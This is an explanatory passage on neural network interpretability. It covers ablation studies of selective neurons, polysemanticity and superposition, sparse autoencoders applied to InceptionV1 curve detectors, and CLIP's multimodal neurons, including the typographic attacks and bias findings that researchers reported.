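A different objection was that readable neurons might not matter much to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation, which means fixing a unit's output at zero and measuring how much worse the network performs. They measured how strongly each unit favored one class with

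$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favorite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A value of 1 means that it fires for one class only, and 0 means that it treats all classes alike.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage, though mainly in the early layers. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might harm performance, and that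 finding the optimal input for single units, as feature visualization does, "may be misleading".

They acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. This distinction matters for the Distill work because curves occur in photographs of clocks, cups, wheels and many other things, so even a perfect curve detector could have low class selectivity.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but found large effects on particular classes. In a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, a loss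 of 23 points on one class lowers it by only about 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

With 365 classes and only 200 test photographs per class, the largest change in accuracy for any one class will be sizable partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, which lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing neurons did. They found that class selectivity, which predicted the loss in overall accuracy poorly, helped to predict the largest loss in any one class. So the two sets of results are compatible, and the later one supports the view that neurons are special directions.

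Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this to groups of neurons. They tested how well VGG-16, another network trained to recognize places, distinguished ski resorts from all other places, a task on which guessing scores 50%. The four most important of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Removing the other 492 instead left it at 77.7%. The researchers chose the units using training images and measured accuracy on different images, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of selection. It shows that readable neurons can matter a great deal, but that recognizing one kind of place depends on a group of them.

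Removing a single neuron can also make a feature look unimportant when other neurons carry it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing a unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words in a language model had almost no effect on predictions, but removing the whole direction for that distinction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size.

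Both sides of the ablation dispute studied batch normalization, a technique that rescales each unit's outputs during training. Morcos and colleagues found lower class selectivity in networks trained with it, and Zhou and colleagues found that it reduced class-specific information in units. InceptionV1 predates the technique, which may be one reason its neurons seemed unusually meaningful to the Distill team, though neither paper tested this.

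### Why polysemantic neurons hinder circuit analysis

The curve circuits were readable because the neurons at both ends of each connection had one meaning each. A positive weight from 4e:55 is ambiguous because it could help a later neuron detect cats, cars or both. *Zoom In* points out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, there are effectively 25 connections that can't be considered individually. The network has only one weight for all of them at each relative position.

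Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" a network into an equivalent one with pure features, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. They also wanted to know why such neurons form, and found a possible answer in one circuit. In mixed4c, two layers before 4e:55, a neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. The weights into the next layer spread the car signal over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a separate car detector.

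The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, which is evidence against the idea that it mixes them because it can't tell them apart. Olah and colleagues called the arrangement superposition and proposed that it saves neurons for more important tasks, a conjecture based on this layout of weights. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

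An invented example shows how a later layer could recover the car. Suppose that four neurons each detect a different dog feature and output 1 when it is present. A car adds 0.5 to all four. A later neuron can then detect cars by taking a weighted sum of their activations $d_1$ to $d_4$ and subtracting a threshold:

$$\text{car} = \max\bigl(0,\; 0.5\,(d_1+d_2+d_3+d_4) - 0.5\bigr)$$

Another neuron can detect the first dog feature with $\max(0,\; d_1 - 0.5)$. The results are as follows.

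| In the image | Four activations | Car output | First dog output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car only | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First dog feature only | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Car and first dog feature | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| First two dog features, no car | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two cases work perfectly because the threshold removes the interference. When a car and a dog appear in the same part of the image, both outputs are twice what they should be. The four activations are also ambiguous, because a very strong first dog feature with weak traces of the other three would produce the same numbers. In the last row, two dog features together produce a false car. The scheme therefore works only if features that share neurons rarely occur together, which is the condition *Zoom In* gives for cars and dogs.

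Spreading the car feature over more neurons reduces the interference. With 100 dog neurons, a car signal of the same length is only 0.1 on each, so one dog feature contributes much less to the car sum.

The threshold also complicates the claim that features correspond to directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that networks need such nonlinear steps to handle interference, and that scaling up a layer's activations can therefore switch later neurons on or off. In the example, doubling the activations for the first dog feature to (2, 0, 0, 0) keeps the direction the same but raises the car output from 0 to 0.5.

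### Splitting neurons with sparse autoencoders

After *Zoom In*, Olah and his collaborators focused less on neurons and more on directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which Olah co-authored, again described features as "represented as directions". It cited word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives approximately "queen", so some directions evidently have a meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Olah and others, 2023) used sparse autoencoders to find such directions in a language model.

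Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, took this method back to the network of the Distill articles. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activations $x$ at one image position as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalizes the total of the $f_i$, so that only a few directions are active at a time. Gorton trained one autoencoder for each of the first five layers, with two to eight times as many directions as input channels. In the last two of these layers, each autoencoder covered only one branch of the layer.

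Gorton then repeated the Distill team's test with drawn curves. Some of the learned directions closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to orientations that had no dedicated neuron, filling several of the gaps in the family. The team had been unable to categorize neuron 44 in the second layer. The autoencoder split it into directions for brightness gradients, color contrast and certain edge patterns. It also split a mixed3b neuron that responds to boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

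The most detailed case is mixed3b neuron 359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three directions, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve direction fell and that of each single-curve direction rose. This fits the suspicion, but the penalty also influences how an autoencoder divides activations, so the trend can't show which division the network uses.

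Gorton presents these results as examples and does not measure how often the method succeeds. The last of the five layers is mixed3b, so the paper doesn't cover 4e:55 or the car circuit.

Orientation varies continuously, so a larger autoencoder might find even more curve detectors by dividing the same circle of orientations into smaller steps. The number of curve features would then depend partly on the autoencoder's size. The interpretability company Goodfire has studied this general problem and argues that meaning can lie in curved structures that no single direction captures.

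### Neurons and learned directions in recent work

Sparse autoencoders do not necessarily make circuits easier to read. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, note that a learned feature typically combines extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinear step. Tracing such features through a layer can therefore produce a circuit too large to analyze. They explore transcoders instead, which replace the layer's computation with a wider, sparser approximation.

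Researchers have also returned to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse-autoencoder features in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. One task was to choose the correct verb form after phrases such as "The parents" or "The parent". They ranked units by their estimated influence on the choice, kept the top ones, and fixed the rest at their average activation. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct form. Neurons did as well as autoencoder features in circuits of the same size.

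Earlier comparisons had favored autoencoders partly because they used a layer's output, after further weights have mixed its neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, where the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, and the circuits were about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. They also note that an autoencoder's approximation leaves an error that nobody can interpret, and that one feature may split into several or fail to fire where a more specific feature fires instead, so learned features can be polysemantic too.

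They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

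This weakens the case for abandoning neurons, but it doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. A circuit can be small because few neurons matter for one task, even if each of them does something unrelated in other tasks. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

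Others have pursued the 2020 hope of training networks to be readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a language model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, but sparser weights made the models less capable.

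A third option is to look for groups of directions instead of single ones. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes an attempt to separate an image's content from its style in the vision model Swin Base. An image's content could be identified much better from the group of directions learned for content than from the group learned for style. The same procedure failed to separate content from category, and both groups held nearly the same information about content.

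## The Spider-Man neuron and other neurons in CLIP

The cat-and-car neuron counts as polysemantic because nobody found anything cats and car fronts have in common. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described neurons that are harder to classify. Each responds to things that look nothing alike but that people readily associate with one another, such as a photograph, a drawing and a written word.

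These neurons are part of CLIP, which OpenAI had announced two months earlier. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Each network outputs a list of numbers, and training adjusts both so that a picture and its own caption get similar lists. The measure of similarity between an image $I$ and a text $t$ is

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t) = \frac{M_{\text{image}}(I)\cdot M_{\text{text}}(t)}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

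where $M_{\text{image}}$ and $M_{\text{text}}$ are the two networks. To classify a photograph, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each possible class and picks the one with the highest similarity.

Goh and colleagues studied CLIP's image network, mainly a mid-sized convolutional version called RN50x4, and focused on its last convolutional layer. This network receives only pixels, so when one of its neurons responds to a word, the word is visible in the picture.

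### The Spider-Man neuron and the Halle Berry neuron

Unit 244 responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of the hero, and to images of the word "spider". It also responds to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man comics and films. The article contrasts it with a person detector from InceptionV1 that responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text.

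OpenAI compared unit 244 to a neuron that Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded in a human brain in 2005. That neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name, but not to other names.

The Spider-Man neuron resembles the Halle Berry neuron only to a limited extent. The Halle Berry neuron responded to one person in several forms, whereas the Spider-Man neuron also responds to real spiders. Many CLIP neurons also fire weakly for related things, as a Barack Obama neuron does for Michelle Obama. For this reason Goh and colleagues distinguished them from "grandmother neurons", hypothetical brain cells that each respond to one specific thing. They also avoided "concept neurons", a term some neuroscientists use for cells like those Quiroga found, because it might lead people to read too much into the artificial neurons. They preferred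 to compare the neurons to topics. Quiroga had also linked his finding to memory, which has no counterpart in the CLIP experiments. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognize with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one.

### How the team examined the neurons

For a neuron with several triggers, an ordinary feature visualization often shows only one or blends them into nonsense. Goh and colleagues therefore made separate images for separate themes, or facets, including faces, text, logos, architecture, indoor scenes and nature. For each theme they collected example pictures and trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish them from other photographs, using the activations of an earlier layer. They then searched for the image $x$ that maximizes

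$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\bigl(g(x)\odot \nabla f(g(x))\bigr)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the earlier layer's activations, $f$ is the rest of the computation up to the neuron, $w$ is the classifier's weights, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The first term is the neuron's activation. The second rewards activations typical of the theme, each weighted by how much it would raise the neuron's activation, so the text facet tends to show letters that excite this neuron. Because the researchers choose the themes, a face in the face facet shows what kind of face most excites the neuron, but doesn't establish that the neuron responds strongly to faces.

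"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" also examines dataset examples and reports which English words, shown to the network as images, activated each neuron most. For a few neurons, Nick Cammarata labeled more than 1,500 images by hand, using the same blind procedure as for the curve detector.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" used about 650 hand-labeled images to study a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. Of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to him. Weaker activations included people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Another neuron responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, especially the word "Ghana". Its medium-strength activations were much more common and were mostly for people of African descent, so the top images alone would not show most of what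 the neuron responds to. The paper suggests that ethnicity is weak evidence of a region but is present in every picture of people, while flags are strong evidence but rare.

### What the neurons respond to

OpenAI described the majority of neurons in RN50x4 as "readily interpretable". In a sample of 50 neurons from the layer the article studied, the team judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%) and 18% polysemantic, and could not interpret the remaining 6%. Olah estimated a much smaller share for InceptionV1, roughly 3,000 out of 10,000, but that estimate covered the whole network. The OpenAI team also relied on its own judgment and counted a neuron like unit 244 as interpretable, so the 76% depends on accepting that a group of associated things is one idea.

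Some neurons respond to particular people, and Donald Trump was the only person with a neuron in every CLIP model the team examined. Region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, and to local architecture, clothing, wildlife and faces. Many also fire for their region on an unlabeled world map. By a fairly conservative definition, about 4% of the neurons are regional. Emotion neurons respond to facial expressions, body language and words. For example, a happiness neuron fires for smiles and for the word "joy".

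To see how the network uses such neurons, the team trained a sparse linear probe, which is a classifier that computes the score for each ImageNet class as a weighted sum of activations,

$$s_c = \sum_i w_{c,i}\, a_i$$

with a penalty that makes most of the weights $w_{c,i}$ zero. On average, each class used only three neurons. The correct class was among the five highest scores for 56.4% of images, which is poor for a modern classifier but surprisingly good for so few neurons. Some neurons served many related classes. A bird neuron contributed to bald eagle, magpie and albatross, and a string-instrument neuron to violin, cello and banjo. Classes that share such a neuron have to differ in their other weights.

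CLIP represents emotions that have no dedicated neuron by combining other neurons in a similar way. The team traced the phrase "I feel bored" from the text network back to the image neurons and found that it corresponds roughly to a "relaxed" neuron plus a "grumpy" one. They removed neurons that respond to pairs of letters from these combinations by hand, so the published sums are simpler than what the network computes.

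### One idea or several?

Goh and colleagues called the CLIP neurons they studied extreme examples of multifaceted neurons, which respond to different-looking cases of one thing. The finance neuron, unit 1330, fits this description well. It responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and a person would naturally say both are about money.

The same reasoning fits less well for unit 1895, a "Middle East" neuron that OpenAI found to be associated with terrorism, because terrorism is not a form in which a region can appear. The association presumably comes from the pictures and captions that CLIP was trained on, and OpenAI reported it as a harmful bias. The bias also extends beyond this neuron. When the team compared the layer's activations for images of different words, the closest match to "Terrorist", apart from words containing "terror", was "Muslims".

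Nothing in the activations separates the two cases. Both neurons respond to things that tend to occur together online, and the finance neuron seems to represent one idea because people find that connection reasonable. Calling the neurons topics avoids the problem, but a topic can include almost anything that people mention together, so it is hard to think of a response that would prove the label wrong.

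The article also describes intermediate cases, which it calls conjoined neurons. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which share little except their first letters. The researchers could not rule out coincidence, but suggested that such neurons might be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet distinguish the words. Later authors have not agreed on one description of the CLIP neurons. *Multimodal Neurons* distinguishes its main examples from polysemantic neurons, but *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) summarizes the discovery as "multimodal polysemantic neurons".

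*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) tested whether CLIP's image network represents a written word in the same way as the thing it names. Using only the image network, the researchers matched photographs to images of written class names. On ImageNet, 10.6% of the matches were correct, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes, so the network's representations of words and scenes have something in common. The researchers could also separate the two by training a linear projection of the network's output to keep visual content and discard spelling. With this projection, accuracy at classifying ordinary photographs fell only from 57% to 50%, while accuracy at matching images of real words to the same words as text fell from 76% to 1%.

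Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues placed words over photographs in *Language-biased image classification* (2022). People are slower to categorize a picture when the word on it is close in meaning to what the picture shows, which suggests that words and pictures activate the same representations. In CLIP, added words often changed the classification, but words close in meaning to the picture were no more likely to do so than unrelated ones. The result was the same for RN50x4. Lemesle and colleagues concluded that the image network does not use shared representations for words and pictures.

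That claim is probably too strong, because the other study found above-chance matching. Both studies examined the network's final output, so they could easily have missed a small number of neurons that respond to both a word and its object. Still, their results make it unlikely that CLIP as a whole has merged the word "spider" and the animal into one concept, even if unit 244 fires for both.

### Whether the neurons affect the answer

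If the finance neuron helps to produce the answer "piggy bank", writing "$$$" on an unrelated picture should push CLIP toward that answer. Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found that CLIP labeled a picture of a dog with dollar signs over it as a piggy bank. They called this a typographic attack. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, adding "$$$" made CLIP answer "piggy bank" for 36% of them, and adding the word "trash" made it answer "waste container" for 95%. The team had found both attacks by looking for neurons that respond to particular text, so they had used individual neurons to predict CLIP's errors correctly.

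The attacks don't prove that these particular neurons were responsible, because writing on a picture changes the activations of many neurons at once. The researchers tested the emotion neurons more directly, in a smaller check. They gave the network a blank image, artificially raised the activation of one neuron, and confirmed that the score for the corresponding emotion word went up.

In versions of CLIP that use a transformer as the image network, the influence of text seems to depend on components other than neurons. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced it to attention heads, which move information between different parts of the image. Switching off at most about 10% of the heads raised accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 22 percentage points on one benchmark and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one point. *Label-Free Localization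 and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also looks for the components responsible among attention heads. RN50x4 is mostly convolutional, so its neurons may play a larger role than those of a transformer.

### The missing San Francisco neuron

OpenAI also reported finding no San Francisco neuron in CLIP, even though the model could often recognize which of the researchers' own photographs were taken in the city, and sometimes even the neighborhood. CLIP did not seem to represent the city by combining simpler neurons either, such as one for California and one for cities. The researchers believed that the information was somewhere in the activations, "either as a direction or as some other more complex manifold" (a curved structure).

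The evidence that CLIP recognizes the city is partly anecdotal, although its developers had separately shown that it can locate photographs precisely. The failure to find a neuron for the city matters because the team was looking for a specific, familiar concept in a layer where it had found most neurons readable. No list of neurons, however long, therefore covers everything the network can recognize.

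### Later measurements

Research since 2021 has confirmed that some neurons respond to the same concept in words and images, but gives less reason to think that such neurons are typical. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) tested a convolutional CLIP model on color names printed in other colors. On a white background, the model named the written color 81% of the time and the color of the letters 17% of the time. They found many neurons that respond to text, especially in the deepest layers, and fewer that respond to both a particular color and its written name. Some of the neurons that respond to both were in early layers, where nobody had reported them before. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports neurons with matching responses to images and text, in later models that take both as input.

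Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured what neurons contribute to the output of a transformer CLIP. A neuron's direct contribution is negligible, and removing it reveals little because other neurons make up for the loss. They therefore calculated its effect by way of the later attention heads:

$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l,h,i} p_i(I)\, a_i^{l,h}(I)\; P\,W^{l,h} w_n$$

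Here $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at image position $i$, and $a_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ in later layer $l$ gives to that position. The remaining terms are fixed weights that carry the neuron's signal $w_n$ to the output. For each neuron, this effect was significant for less than 2% of images and had nearly the same direction every time. Because CLIP maps images and texts into the same output space, the researchers could describe each direction as a sum of a few text embeddings.

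The descriptions often combined several concepts. One neuron's list included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a yacht, a convertible and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. Gandelsman and colleagues treat the mixture of ships and cars as polysemantic. Most of the list could also fit under "luxury", but the bullmastiff would not.

The researchers also used these overlaps to fool CLIP. To make it mistake a dog for a deer, they looked for words that shared neurons with "deer" and had an image generator add the things those words named to pictures of dogs. About 23% of the pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3% when the neurons were chosen at random. For four other pairs of classes, the rate was only 5% to 8%. Each attack drew on 100 neurons, so the results show that unrelated concepts overlap in groups of neurons but are weaker evidence about any single neuron.

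In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) used a separate vision model to score each unit by how similar the images that activate it are. The best original units in a transformer CLIP scored 0.01 in each layer they tested, while the best sparse-autoencoder units scored up to 1.00. The best units scored at least 0.57 even in autoencoders with no more units than the original layer. When 71 participants judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, they agreed with the score 79% of the time.

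These results are weaker evidence against the Spider-Man neuron than they appear. The score rewards images that look alike, and a spider, a man in a costume and a printed word look different. Even a perfectly consistent multifaceted neuron would therefore score badly, as would one that mixes cats and cars. Also, unlike the channels in RN50x4, the original units were coordinates of the transformer's running total, to which many neurons contribute.

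*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) groups the images that activate a neuron most by which units in the previous layer contributed. It then splits the neuron into one subunit per group, dividing the incoming weights so that the subunits' values always add up to the neuron's original value. In the main tests, on the vision model DINOv2, the images activating each subunit were much more alike than those activating the original neurons, and the network's accuracy did not change. Applied to unit 244, such a method could show whether spiders and the word "spider" activate the neuron through separate routes. Separate routes would not prove that the neuron represents separate ideas, since InceptionV1's dog-head detector also has separate routes for a single idea.
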